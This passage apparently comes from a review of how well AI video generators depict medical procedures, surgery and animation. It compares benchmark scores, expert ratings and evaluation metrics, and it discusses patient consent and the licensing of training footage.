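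Using GPT-4o as the judge is a possible weakness. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, a review of research on still images, describes a comparison in which ChatGPT-4o rated AI illustrations of eye procedures more favourably than human reviewers did. In Tan and colleagues' check, however, GPT-4o and human reviewers disagreed about success on only 2 of 450 clips. Agreement is easy when most clips plainly fail, and on the finer five-point scores the two differed by 1.0 to 1.7 points on average. GPT-4o also passed only 93% of a small set of real reference videos, so H3's 28% should be compared with about 93% rather than 100%.

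Tan and colleagues left out closed models. Zhang and colleagues included eight of them in Sci-VBench, for which experts wrote 1,253 science prompts, each with a scoring guide. Because commercial access is expensive, they tested the closed models on only 150 prompts, 16 of them about healthcare. A language model used the guides to score the clips from 1 to 5 on scientific correctness, following the prompt and consistency over time. The healthcare scores, averaged over these three criteria, were 2.97 for Sora 2, 2.90 for Gemini Omni Flash, 2.58 for Seedance 2.0 and 1.99 for MiniMax H3. Sixteen prompts are too few to rank the top models, but even the highest score is only about the middle of the scale, and OpenAI has since withdrawn Sora 2.

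The gap between closed and open models is much wider in Sci-VBench's expert scores than in the blind votes. In August, visitors to Artificial Analysis liked MiniMax H3 and Gemini Omni Flash about equally for animating still pictures. Across all of Sci-VBench's subjects, experts gave Gemini Omni Flash 3.06 for scientific correctness and H3 only 1.54. The tasks differ, since Sci-VBench uses text prompts, but a hospital that chose H3 for its Elo score could easily get less accurate videos than it expected.

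Clinicians have also been critical of closed models. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), four clinical pharmacists rated health images and videos generated in November 2025. The videos came from Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. For both companies' models, more than 30% of the ratings were negative in nine of ten categories, including accuracy and safety. These figures aren't an error rate for ordinary video requests, because some of the 20 prompts deliberately asked for unsafe content and the main results pool images with videos.

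Zhang and colleagues also improved correctness without any further training. They had a language model rewrite the prompts in more concrete visual terms and gave them to HunyuanVideo 1.5, a newer model related to MedGen's base model. Its score for scientific correctness rose 52%, from 1.45 to 2.20, though that is still poor. Anyone who fine-tunes a generator on medical video should check that it does better than the original generator with better-written prompts.

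Neither Tan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested MedGen. It works from text alone, so it could not continue the opening frames that Tan and colleagues used. Researchers could answer the question simply by giving MedGen and HunyuanVideo the same prompts for specific procedures and having clinicians score the clips blind against a checklist. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that training on medical footage makes a model's hospitals, instruments and bodies look better, but it is unknown whether it also helps the model show procedures correctly.

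### Patients, consent and permitted use

More medical footage might help, but the best of it is hard to get. Sun and colleagues note that high-quality medical videos typically come from universities and similar institutions, which restrict outside access. The most accurate captions come from diagnoses or researchers' own accounts, which cost more and can expose patients' private details. Wang and colleagues presumably used public YouTube videos because they avoid the access problem.

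Public videos raise a problem of consent. Wang and colleagues state that their data comply with YouTube's terms and exclude personal or sensitive content, but the filters they describe do not detect faces or check whether patients consented. A patient who let a clinic post a teaching video in 2015 could hardly have expected it to train a video generator. Tan and colleagues used 290 opening frames from MedVideoCap-55K to generate 1,450 clips, and prompted the models to keep people's identities unchanged. They plan to release the clips, marked as synthetic. Anyone recognisable in an opening frame could then appear in a video of a botched injection that never took place.

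Wang and colleagues say that their dataset is strictly for research and should not be used in other settings, "especially in clinical practice". But they put an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, on the project's code repository. In September 2025 the repository still listed the model as "coming". A licence on code does not necessarily cover the videos or a model trained on them, so a hospital that wanted to show MedGen's clips to patients would need to settle the licensing with the makers first.

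## Can generated surgery be used to teach surgery?

Surgeons have judged generated operations in more detail than the three doctors who compared MedGen's clips. *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3, Google's general-purpose video generator, without fine-tuning it on surgery. The test used 50 scenes from six recorded operations. Eighteen came from laparoscopic hysterectomies, in which surgeons remove the womb using a camera and long instruments passed through small cuts. The other 32 came from operations on the pituitary, a gland under the brain that surgeons reach through the nose. Veo 3 generated the next eight seconds of each scene from one real frame and a prompt naming the operation.

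Two laparoscopic surgeons rated the hysterectomy clips and two neurosurgeons rated the pituitary clips, using the real footage as a reference. They scored each clip from 1 to 5 on four levels of plausibility: how the scene looks, how the instruments behave, how the tissue responds, and whether the actions serve a sensible purpose at that point in the operation. The average scores after one, three and eight seconds were as follows.

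| Level | Hysterectomy, 1 s | 3 s | 8 s | Pituitary, 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 3.72 | 3.69 | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.53 | 3.41 |
| Instruments | 3.36 | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.77 | 2.08 | 1.75 |
| Tissue response | 3.06 | 2.06 | 1.64 | 2.84 | 2.16 | 1.78 |
| Purpose | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.61 | 2.03 | 1.42 | 1.13 |

Picture quality fell only slightly over the eight seconds, but by the end all the other scores were below 2. Under the scoring guide, a 2 for tissue response means errors serious enough to worry an experienced surgeon. A 1 covers errors such as showing no bleeding when a major blood vessel is cut.

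Flaws in picture quality made up only 6.2% of the errors the surgeons identified in the hysterectomy clips and 2.8% in the pituitary clips. Actions with the wrong purpose accounted for about 22% in both. Wrong tissue responses (17.2% and 22.0%), faulty or invented instruments (17.2% and 17.7%) and wrong movements (15.6% and 21.3%) were also common. In one clip, a suction tool dragged away a whole block of gel-foam instead of removing only loose fluid and debris from its surface. In another, Veo 3 showed an instrument wiping the dura, the membrane around the brain, with a cotton pad, whereas the real surgeon had applied biological glue to it.

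The cotton pad shows a difficulty with this test, which is that several next steps can be reasonable after a single frame. A teaching video needs to show a step done properly rather than predict what one surgeon did next. Chen and colleagues partly dealt with this by trying a second prompt that also named the stage of the operation, such as suturing, but it made little difference. With it, the score for purpose after eight seconds rose from 1.61 to 1.81 for hysterectomy and from 1.13 to 1.17 for pituitary surgery.

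Chen and colleagues conclude that the model is fundamentally unable to reason about surgery. This goes further than their evidence, because the second prompt only added the name of the stage to a general template, without specifying what each instrument should do. More concrete prompts improved the science videos that Zhang and colleagues tested, so they might help here too. However, one of the two clips singled out as successes showed a pause in the operation, which is much easier to continue than a stitch.

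Veo 3 is also no longer Google's newest generator. But *SurgTransfer* (2026), a November paper, describes a specialised model that copies an action from one surgical video into another scene, and its scores again fell as the criteria moved from appearance to purpose. Experts gave the model 3.23 for purpose, compared with 2.62 for an earlier model, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

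### Why the picture can be right and the surgery wrong

Veo 3 started from a real frame, which made a realistic appearance easier to produce. One second in, much of the anatomy and lighting could still come from that frame. As the clip went on, the model had to generate more of the content itself, and later frames built on its earlier mistakes.

The most important part of the picture is also small. Qin, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Masks and Trajectories*, point out that most of a typical laparoscopic picture barely changes, while a few pixels of overlap between instrument and tissue can be the difference between coagulation and accidental damage. Suppose the instrument's tip and the tissue it touches fill 2% of the picture. Even if the average squared error there is ten times as large as elsewhere, that region contributes only about 17% of the training loss (0.2/1.18). A model can therefore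 reduce its loss a lot by getting the background right.

Other information isn't visible in the video. A camera records how tissue responds to a grasper, but not how hard the grasper is pulling. A single frame may not show what the surgeon has already done or what is bleeding, and whether a step makes sense depends on both. A trainee is less able to judge generated video than the surgeons in the study, who had years of experience and the real footage for comparison.

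### Giving the model more to go on

One remedy is to supply more surgical examples. For *Ophora*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 162,185 clips, averaging 5.5 seconds, from 9,819 narrated eye operations. They took descriptions of the instruments and steps from the surgeons' narration, using a language model to remove unrelated talk. They trained a general-purpose video generator on these clips, then on 28,175 of them that had no subtitles, watermarks or similar material.

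Like most researchers in this field, they measured the result with Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A neural network first turns every clip into a list of numbers. Then

$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average lists for the real and generated clips, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the numbers vary together within each set. $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FVD is better, but values from different studies are not comparable because they depend on the clips used. Ophora's FVD was 277, compared with 604 for the older medical generator Bora after fine-tuning on the same collection.

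Three ophthalmologists also rated 600 of Ophora's clips on seven criteria, including whether each action had a realistic effect on the tissue. Li and colleagues report high scores for most stages of surgery, but they describe no ratings of real clips or other models' clips for comparison. A score of 2 out of 3 could also mean anything from 50% to 90% realism, so a clip with that score could be badly wrong.

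Other teams give the model a plan to follow. *HieraSurg* (Biagini, Navab and Farshad, 2025) uses two models. The first receives an opening frame, a map of its tissues and tools, and a list of the coming actions, each with an instrument, a verb and a target. It predicts how the map will change, and the second model generates realistic frames to fit the predicted maps. The user supplies the purpose of the step, so the model no longer has to infer it.

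HieraSurg used 65 recorded gallbladder removals, two of them for testing. For 16-second videos at one frame per second, it had an FVD of 312, compared with 443 for its base model fine-tuned on surgery without maps. HieraSurg also compared the real and generated videos using software that detects surgical tools. When the painting model received maps taken from the real operation, the software found 32% of the real video's tools in matching places in the generated one. With predicted maps, it found 14%. The painting model therefore follows maps much better than the first model predicts them, although some mismatches could be reasonable alternatives to what the surgeon did.

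*SAW* (Rapuri, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) leaves less for the model to predict. The user supplies a background frame, a short text, the path of the tool's tip and a mask marking the tissue the tool may touch. The researchers fine-tuned LTX-Video on 11,502 laparoscopic clips and tested it on 542 others, using a version of FVD that is more sensitive to inconsistent motion. SAW scored 199 (lower is better), compared with 547 for SurgSora, another path-guided model fine-tuned on the same clips, and 430 for Wan, which had no surgical training.

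Removing the path worsened SAW's motion score from 199 to 345, but removing the tissue mask changed it only to 200. These tests support the claim that the path controls motion, but provide no evidence that the mask controls what the tool touches. The path is two-dimensional, so a tool could follow it exactly while hovering above the tissue. Rapuri and colleagues added a depth term to the training to discourage this, which slightly improved the motion score, from 208 to 199, but worsened ordinary FVD from 188 to 224.

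Drawing paths and masks takes time, and a teacher may not have a suitable background frame. FLAIR, which Qin and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Masks and Trajectories*, generates a clip from text alone. They assembled 32,293 clips from eleven collections and calculated each clip's optical flow, which is how every part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. One network compresses this motion into a short code. Another learns to predict the code from a written description of the action, such as a grasper lifting the gallbladder. A small add-on then feeds the predicted motion into a video generator already fine-tuned on surgery.

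FLAIR lowered FVD compared with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on three base models, from 1,340 to 1,148 with Wan 2.1, from 2,533 to 1,367 with HunyuanVideo 1.5 and from 1,772 to 1,592 with CogVideoX. Four specialist surgeons also rated whether the instrument, action and target matched the prompt, which is a more useful measure. FLAIR's clips had fewer or less serious errors than the LoRA clips on all three base models, and the confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero. This is good evidence of an improvement, but with only ten clips for each version of each model, it is weak evidence of how often a FLAIR clip would be fit to show a trainee.

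In *Hierarchical Curriculum Learning for Surgical Video Generation*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Open-Sora on video of 43 robotic thyroid operations at one hospital in Seoul. They trained it in three stages, first on 16,000 clips labelled with broad phases of the operation, then on 3,200 labelled with tasks, and finally on 160 labelled with single actions. The last stage reduced FVD from 4,105 to 3,278. Extra training on the task clips for the same number of steps reduced it only to 3,997, which suggests that the action clips helped. The evidence is thin, though, because the test used only 40 real clips and FVD was still 4,608 at the previous checkpoint, 400 steps before the end.

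Six clinicians rated this model 4.33 out of 5 for picture quality, but only 3.50 for anatomy and 3.33 for clinical reliability. The detailed labels cover only the final phase, when surgeons remove the specimen and close the wound. The dissection around the nerve that controls the voice, where a mistake can do lasting harm, has only the broad labels.

### Which scores agree with surgeons?

A generated clip can show the wrong step without worsening the FVD score if similar clips appear in the real set. In HieraSurg's 16-second test, replacing the real maps with predicted ones cut agreement on tools by more than half, yet FVD improved from 351 to 312. In their survey, Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of the other general measures in common use, none of which reflects whether the procedure or the anatomy is right.

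In *OphEdit*, Jangir, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) found that a doctor's scores disagreed with FVD. Their method edits clips made by Ophora, for instance by swapping one instrument for another, and reuses some of the model's internal values from the original clip so that the eye keeps its shape. An ophthalmologist scored 19 edits without knowing which method had produced each clip. The final version of OphEdit scored 0.55 out of 1 for carrying out the requested operation, compared with 0.47 for a simpler version, but its FVD was worse (1,550 against 1,388).

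These differences are small. Each edit could earn 2 points, for a maximum of 38, so the two scores correspond to 21 and 18 points. OphEdit's overall lead over its nearest rivals, 0.66 to 0.63, is a single point. The anatomy score changed more, falling from 1.00 to 0.11, when Jangir and colleagues generated clips from the new prompts without reusing any values from the original. Such a low score is hard to reconcile with Ophora's earlier high ratings, unless the ophthalmologist was partly judging whether the eye still matched the original clip.

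SurgMetrics, which Qin and colleagues published with FLAIR, is an attempt to score surgical video automatically. They took real laparoscopic clips and damaged them in 21 controlled ways, for example by deforming an instrument or making the motion jerky. They trained a network to estimate the severity of six kinds of fault: implausible content, poor appearance, drift, deformed instruments, deformed tissue and unstable local movement. A separate score measures how far a clip is from real laparoscopic video.

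They checked the six fault scores against the four surgeons' ratings of 90 generated clips. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, where 1 means the software and the surgeons ranked the clips identically. The correlation with overall quality was 0.85, and still 0.73 after adjusting for which model made each clip. None of the other automatic scores in these studies is nearly as well supported. Biagini and colleagues report no ratings by surgeons, and neither do Rapuri and colleagues.

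Even so, SurgMetrics measures visible defects. It analyses the video without the prompt, so it cannot check whether the clip shows the action the user asked for, and the surgeons had to rate that separately. A smooth, realistic clip of an instrument clipping the wrong duct could score well. The check also covers only laparoscopic video, so it is not evidence that SurgMetrics works for eye or brain surgery. FLAIR did not reduce every fault. With CogVideoX, for example, the score for implausible content worsened from 0.08 to 0.16.

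### Training software with generated clips

The best evidence that generated surgery is useful comes from training other software. Li and colleagues added Ophora's clips to the real training videos for two programs that recognise the steps of eye operations. The better program's accuracy in naming the phase of surgery rose from 37.9% to 42.2% on real test videos. Both programs improved on every measure reported. The collection they used has more than 14,000 labelled phases, so this result is far more convincing than MedGen's gain, which was probably a single clip.

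Rapuri and colleagues used SAW to generate 287 videos of two rare surgical actions, clipping and cutting. Adding these to the training data raised one recognition program's F1 score from 20.9% to 43.1% for clipping and from 0% to 8.3% for cutting. A stronger program improved at cutting, from 30.8% to 47.1%, but got slightly worse at clipping. The test set contained only 29 videos of clipping and 20 of cutting. The researchers also did not test whether training the programs on the real examples more often would work as well, so some of the gain may come from more balanced training data.

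None of this shows that the clips are fit for teaching people. A recognition program only has to name the action, so it can learn from a clip in which the scissors look right but the tissue parts in an impossible way. Bora's clips followed prompts much less well than Ophora's, but they still raised accuracy in Li and colleagues' test, though by less.

### Simulation needs the right response to a wrong move

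In a simulator, the trainee controls the instruments, so the software must show what happens after any movement, including a bad one. A cut artery has to bleed at a believable rate, and the picture has to keep up with the trainee's hands. In this field, a world model is one that predicts how a scene changes in response to an action. Huang and colleagues describe surgical world models as preliminary.

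As a first step, Rapuri and colleagues took tool paths from a simulator with an empty background and used SAW to add the tools to a real surgical scene, with the tissue deforming around them. They present this as a proof of concept and report no measurements, and it does not yet run in real time. Another model, *SurgGenesis* (2026), continues a video of an operation from written instructions, so using it is closer to choosing the next step than to moving a scalpel.

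A different design, SWoMo, keeps more of the physics outside the video generator. According to Huang and colleagues, it uses a rule-based simulator to calculate how instruments and tissue interact in cataract surgery, and a diffusion model only to make the result look real. This seems more promising for practising surgery, because developers can test the rules separately from the video. Trainees will still learn the wrong lesson if the rules are wrong or the video doesn't follow them. Testing a simulator therefore means making deliberate surgical mistakes in it and comparing the consequences with real surgery or measured tissue, as well as asking surgeons whether the video looks plausible.

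### Has anyone learned surgery from it?

There appears to be no published study that tested how well trainees learned an operation from generated surgical footage. Cho, Hiesinger and colleagues (2024) presented SurGen, which generates videos of gallbladder surgery, as a potentially valuable tool for trainees, based on video metrics and a classifier. Two years later, Kong and colleagues listed the effect on training outcomes among the things they had not yet measured.

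Surgical trainees need more teaching material. General surgery residents complete an average of only 33.8 operations on children, or 3.7% of their total, according to *Educational impact and cost efficiency of AI-enhanced videos in pediatric surgery training*, a 2026 study of video teaching. "AI-enhanced" can mean a real recording with generated narration or graphics, so better results from such videos would not by themselves show that trainees can learn from generated operations.

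Teaching with a fixed clip is in one way less demanding than simulation, because a surgeon can generate twenty versions, discard nineteen and explain the remaining one. Chen and colleagues' surgeons found one dissection by Veo 3 "relatively natural", with few errors. Choosing clips this way works only if the reviewing surgeon notices subtle mistakes in pressure, depth or sequence, because a trainee may copy them. A proper trial would compare trainees who watched reviewed generated clips with trainees who watched real recordings. Assessors who did not know which group each trainee was in would score them all on a practice model. Because an average score could hide a bad habit, the assessors should also count how often trainees repeat errors that appeared in the clips.

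For common operations, generated video would have to compete with recordings of real operations, which show what happened to a real patient. It would be more useful for rare complications, such as a tear in the back of the lens capsule during cataract surgery, but the models have the fewest examples of these. SAW's training clips included 8,822 of dissecting and only 273 of cutting. A surgeon could partly make up for the missing examples by drawing the tool's path or the tissue map by hand. The surgeon would then be supplying most of the surgical knowledge in the video, and would still need to check how the generated tissue responds.

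## What does animation require of a video model, and do specialised models provide it?

Animators often want physically impossible movement, which would ruin a generated video of a surgical operation. *AniMatrix* (2026), from Tencent's HY team, describes how a character leaping in anime (Japanese animation) squeezes down, stretches explosively, hangs in mid-air for emphasis and lands on an "impact frame" that breaks the perspective. Animators also hold one drawing for several frames, smear a fast-moving arm across the picture, or shrink a character to childlike proportions in mid-battle to relieve the tension.

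A model trained mostly on live action tends to remove such effects. According to Tencent's team, fine-tuning a general generator on anime gives smooth but flat motion. Adding far more anime does not solve the problem by itself, because studios and directors follow thousands of conflicting conventions, whereas all real footage follows the same physical laws. A model trained on all of these conventions at once can break down.

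In an experiment at Bilibili, a Chinese streaming service and anime producer, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general model on animation, 85% of it two-dimensional. The model was still consistently better at 3D animation. Their paper, *Exploring the Frontiers of Animation Video Generation in the Sora Era*, attributes this to the model's earlier training on real video, because software such as Unreal Engine renders 3D scenes according to physical rules. Two-dimensional styles also vary more, which would make them harder to learn.

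Live-action standards also affect the choice of training clips. Tencent's team found that ordinary quality filters misclassify held drawings and smears as defects. Fréchet video distance did not match an ophthalmologist's scores for edited eye surgery, and it was misleading for animation too. Clips that people rated highly for artistic motion often scored worse on this metric because they moved less like the natural video used as the reference.

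### What more cartoon footage adds

*MagicAnime* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compiles 400,000 clips from American, Japanese and Chinese animation. It also uses 100 cartoon faces to test older programs that make a still portrait speak. EchoMimic produced a valid result for only 20% of the faces, AniPortrait for 40% and Hallo for 55%. These programs rely on software that locates human facial features, which can fail completely on a character such as a talking bear.

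AniPortrait's success rate stayed at 40% after fine-tuning on 2,900 of the clips. When it did work, its pictures were slightly closer to the real animation than before, with the signal-to-noise ratio rising from 15.78 to 16.25 decibels, equivalent to about 10% less squared error. On a second task, copying facial movements from a video, every reported score was unchanged. The measured gain was therefore small and limited to one task, though Xu and colleagues call it significant.

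Random, meaningless speech gave a slightly better score than the correct soundtrack, 16.35 against 16.25. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because many cartoon mouths open and close mechanically. The model may also use little of the sound. Either way, the score is of little use for checking whether a cartoon nurse's lips match her words.

### AniSora: choosing the frames and the moving region

AniSora, a model by Jiang and colleagues, gives the animator more control. They cut a million animation videos into clips, filtered the clips for text, movement, appearance and length, and kept about 10% of them, which came to more than 10 million. They then fine-tuned CogVideoX, a general video generator, on these clips.

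An animator can supply finished pictures for any points in the clip. The program places each encoded picture at its position in a guide sequence, $G$, and fills the other positions with zeros. A second sequence, the mask $M$, marks which positions contain a picture. If a clip has five compressed frames and the animator supplies the first and last, then

$$G = (g_1, 0, 0, 0, g_5), \qquad M = (1, 0, 0, 0, 1).$$

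The transformer receives both sequences along with the noise and the prompt. During training, the team varied which frames they gave the model, so the same model can continue from an opening frame, lead up to a final one or fill the gap between two. Filling the gap, called inbetweening, takes up much of an animator's time.

Another mask lets the animator mark the area of the picture that may move, such as one speaker's face, while the rest should stay still. On 200 test images, the precision of AniSora's motion control was 0.96 with the mask and 0.50 without it. An earlier system, AnimateAnything, scored 0.61.

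Twenty expert volunteers rated AniSora and five other models from 1 to 5 on six aspects of quality, using prompts based on 948 animation clips. AniSora scored 70.1 overall, well above its base model's 53.3 but close to the 69.6 of MiniMax's general model. It had the lowest automatic score for amount of movement, at 48.5, while the others ranged from 68 to 79. Jiang and colleagues explain that large movements often caused distortion, so they balanced movement against quality. This compromise is reasonable for a talking head, but it loses much of the exaggeration animators want. Supplying more keyframes raised the movement score to 58.1.

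General-purpose scores were of little help in judging generated animation. On some measures in VBench, the test MedGen's was based on, poor generated clips scored higher than the original animation. *Aligning Anime Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a later remedy, AnimeReward, which uses specialised models to imitate human ratings of different aspects of anime quality.

### ToonComposer: leaving the exaggeration to the artist

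ToonCrafter, an earlier model for inbetweening, learned the look of cartoons while keeping what it had learned about motion from general video. *ToonComposer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Wan 2.1. An artist supplies at least one coloured frame and one line drawing, and the model fills in and colours the rest.

The program converts each drawing into tokens and gives them the time position of the matching video frame, so a drawing for frame 20 influences the picture around frame 20. The artist can adjust how closely the model follows the drawing, or mark blank areas for the model to fill in. A small add-on, similar to LoRA, adapts the model to cartoons. It applies attention only within each frame, so it can change how things look without directly relearning how they move.

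This works best if the artist's drawings contain the exaggeration. In one example, a single final sketch and the prompt "an old man turns back" produced a man who only turned round. After the artist added a sketch for the middle of the clip, the man picked up a fruit before turning round.

Li and colleagues trained ToonComposer on 37,000 cartoon clips, with sketches that software had drawn from the frames. For a more realistic test, professional artists drew the opening and closing sketches of 30 scenes. Forty-seven people then compared four systems on 30 samples taken from this test and another that used software-drawn sketches. They chose ToonComposer 71% of the time for appearance and 69% for motion, where chance would give 25%. ToonCrafter came second with 17% and 18%. Li and colleagues do not say whether any of the 47 were animators.

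The other two systems, AniDoc and LVCD, normally colour a complete set of drawings. Here ToonCrafter had to draw the missing ones first, and its mistakes carried over into their output. The result is good evidence that ToonComposer does better with very few sketches, but not that it beats AniDoc and LVCD when an artist has drawn every frame.

### AniMatrix: teaching the model which distortions are deliberate

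Tencent built AniMatrix to replace the live-action sense of motion that ToonComposer preserves. The team started from Wan 2.2 and 150 million anime clips. Software cut the clips to 6 million, and professional reviewers accepted about a million of those. AniMatrix also takes production tags for style, motion, camera and effects, such as "smear" or "dolly zoom", and treats them as stricter instructions than the rest of the prompt. Training moved gradually from nearly realistic motion to extreme deformation, because starting with the full range made the model collapse.

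The last stage uses preferences to separate deliberate distortion from breakdown. For each of about 10,000 prompts, AniMatrix generated four clips. A scoring model called the Judge marked them for facial structure, limbs, steady lines and coherent motion, and software paired better clips with worse ones. When the scores were close, as they were for about 30% of the prompts, expert animators also chose between clips. Training on the resulting 50,000 or so pairs minimises the average of

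$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(E^{w}_{\text{ref}} - E^{w}_{\theta}) - (E^{l}_{\text{ref}} - E^{l}_{\theta})\Big]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

$E$ is the squared error in removing noise from a clip. The labels $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected clips. The subscript $\theta$ refers to the model in training, and "ref" refers to a frozen copy from before this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. At the start the two models are identical, so the expression in square brackets is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model improves on preferred clips relative to rejected ones.

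The Judge must be able to tell a deliberate distortion from an error. It learned from about 20,000 clips that reviewers had accepted, using their scores for motion, picture quality, consistent subjects and agreement with the text. Accepted clips should contain few collapsed faces or limbs, and the scores don't rate them separately. The animators' direct choices are therefore probably the better source of this distinction.

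Fifteen professionals with at least three years' experience in animation or motion graphics rated the final model on 500 prompts, with three raters for each prompt. Their average scores out of 5 were as follows.

| Quality | Wan 2.2 | Seedance-Pro 1.0 | AniMatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the first frame | 4.05 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Following the prompt | 2.93 | 3.12 | 3.82 |
| Artistic motion | 3.05 | 3.26 | 3.81 |
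| Freedom from unintended distortion | 3.44 | 3.84 | 3.82 |
| Overall look | 3.98 | 4.09 | 4.19 |

This is the best rating panel in any of these studies, and the gain in artistic motion is substantial. The preference training aimed mainly to prevent unintended distortion, and AniMatrix also did better on this than its base model, Wan 2.2, but only matched Seedance. Because the data, tags and training stages all changed together, we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped.

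The prompts somewhat favoured AniMatrix because they covered its own system of tags, which the team had to rewrite in ordinary language for the other models. By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, ByteDance had also released Seedance 2.0, so the results are weak evidence about today's best general models. Tencent's team acknowledges that AniMatrix still tends towards the even motion of its base model, which dampens the uneven timing of professional anime. More than 60 studios nevertheless use it through Tencent's production platform.

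### Writing the animation as a program

A language model can avoid a video generator's biases, including its bias toward realistic motion, by writing the animation as code, as Manimator and Code2Video do. DoNews' *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了* explains that a program can produce the whole video if a function can calculate the picture for any given moment. To squash a ball, for example, the program can multiply its height by 0.7 and its width by 1/0.7, which keeps its area the same.

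The results have become much more elaborate. 凤凰网's *Claude新模型疑似曝光* (2026) reported in November that users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, had made a 65-second film in a hand-drawn style. Claude cannot generate video frames as Seedance does, so it wrote code for the characters, scenes and music. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt to game AI from rough color blocks* describes similar 3D work, in which code calculates the shapes and surface textures. Anthropic's *HyperFrames by HeyGen* describes how users can also connect Claude to HyperFrames, a tool from the avatar company HeyGen that turns web-page code into explainer videos.

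深眸财经 argues that the advantage over a video generator is easier correction, not greater realism. To change a shot, a user edits a few lines instead of generating new clips until one is acceptable. But first drafts vary widely. *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do* (Karo, MacLellan and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from 21 writers who had each asked for a video about their own publication. The scores ranged from 0 to 10, with a median of 6. One writer's score rose from 5 to 7.5 after she revised her video.

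Code alone does not give photographic realism, so some film-makers combine it with other methods. In one film that DoNews describes, the image generator Midjourney made the base pictures, while Claude Opus 5.5 planned the shots and animated them with code. DoNews notes that Opus 5.5 cannot watch video, so a person still needs to check the movement.

### Correcting the blood flow in a heart

Suppose a hospital's animation shows red blood cells flowing from the aorta, the body's main artery, into the left ventricle, when they should flow the other way. Backward flow through the valve between the two is a real disease, so the video would show a leaking valve while the narrator describes a healthy one.

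With AniSora, an illustrator could supply three frames showing a marked cell in the ventricle, then at the valve, then in the aorta. The marking and the middle frame are important for showing direction, because in a steady stream of identical cells the first and last frames can look the same whichever way the cells are moving. The motion mask could keep the rest of the heart still, but it doesn't control which way things move.

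With ToonComposer, line drawings and one coloured frame to set the style could serve the same purpose. The illustrator should draw the valve in each sketch, because otherwise the model would determine when it opens. The model may also fill areas left blank with invented anatomy.

With AniMatrix, the hospital could supply a correct opening frame, rewrite the prompt and generate the clip again. The direction of flow would probably have to go in the free text, which guides the model less strictly than the tags do. Standards meant for entertainment could also conflict with medical accuracy. Tencent's raters were to count "liquid flowing upward" as a fault in artistic motion, but blood leaving the heart flows upwards into the aorta.

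In code, the correction can be tiny. Let $h$ be a cell's height, from 0 in the ventricle to 100 in the aorta, and let each journey take two seconds. The faulty and corrected lines might be

$$h_{\text{wrong}}(t) = 100\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{t}{2} \bmod 1\right)\right], \qquad h_{\text{right}}(t) = 100\left(\tfrac{t}{2} \bmod 1\right),$$

where "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point, so that the journey repeats. After half a second the cell is at 75 and falling in the wrong version, and at 25 and rising in the right one. Removing "1 −" reverses every cell that uses this line without changing the labels, colours or walls. Someone still has to notice the error and check the valve, which may follow a separate line of code. Otherwise the cells could pass through it while it is shut.

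For this kind of correction, code is the best of the four methods. If the hospital wants a more lifelike heart, it could use a medically approved illustration as the background and use code to animate only the cells, valves and labels.

There is little evidence on animated medical explainers, so this recommendation rests on how the methods work. The tests of AniSora, ToonComposer and AniMatrix used entertainment animation, and the writers in Karo and colleagues' test were promoting their own publications. MedGen included medical animation, but its scores measured picture quality, not accuracy. A useful trial would make the same explainers with code and with a generator, then have clinicians count the errors and record how long each error took to fix.

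### Whose drawings trained the models?

Animation models are trained on other people's drawings, and the developers say little about whether those people agreed. In an earlier preprint, *AniSora* (2025), Jiang and colleagues report that many of their training videos had subtitles and platform watermarks, which the model sometimes reproduced. They stopped this by fine-tuning the model on 790,000 clean clips, which improved the output but also removed a visible clue to where the footage came from. Bilibili may hold rights to some of the material, but the published paper does not list the works or their licences.

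Developers usually defend their data by citing limits on its use. Xu and colleagues restrict MagicAnime to researchers who sign an agreement, which controls who receives the clips but does not establish that the film-makers consented. Tencent's team describes AniMatrix's material as "publicly available" and processed solely for research, yet studios now use the model commercially. Public availability also does not mean that a film's owner has allowed a company to train on it. Li and colleagues thank two studios for permission to use the films on which they evaluated ToonComposer, but say only that the training clips came from internal sources.

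An artist can object even when a studio has agreed, since the studio may own the drawings and the artist may have had no say. AniMatrix also raises a problem of credit, because it has style tags named after the directors Hayao Miyazaki and Makoto Shinkai, although many other people drew their films. Li and colleagues argue that inbetweening and colouring need less creative input, and that automating them lets artists focus on the key drawings. An animator who earns a living from inbetweening has good reason to disagree, especially if the model learned from that animator's drawings.

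Studios are divided over AI. Nwaenie reports in *Trained on 1 Million Videos* that Sony's anime company, Crunchyroll, had ruled out AI in anime production shortly before Bilibili released AniSora, although Sony also owned 4.98% of Bilibili. Netflix had helped to fund research on a video model with similar uses. Disney's abandoned agreement with OpenAI shows that a large owner may be willing to license its characters. A hospital can avoid part of the dispute by commissioning an illustrator who agrees to have the drawings animated and receives credit for them. But if it animates them with ToonComposer, the question of consent remains for the model's training clips.

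## How accurate are generated health education videos?

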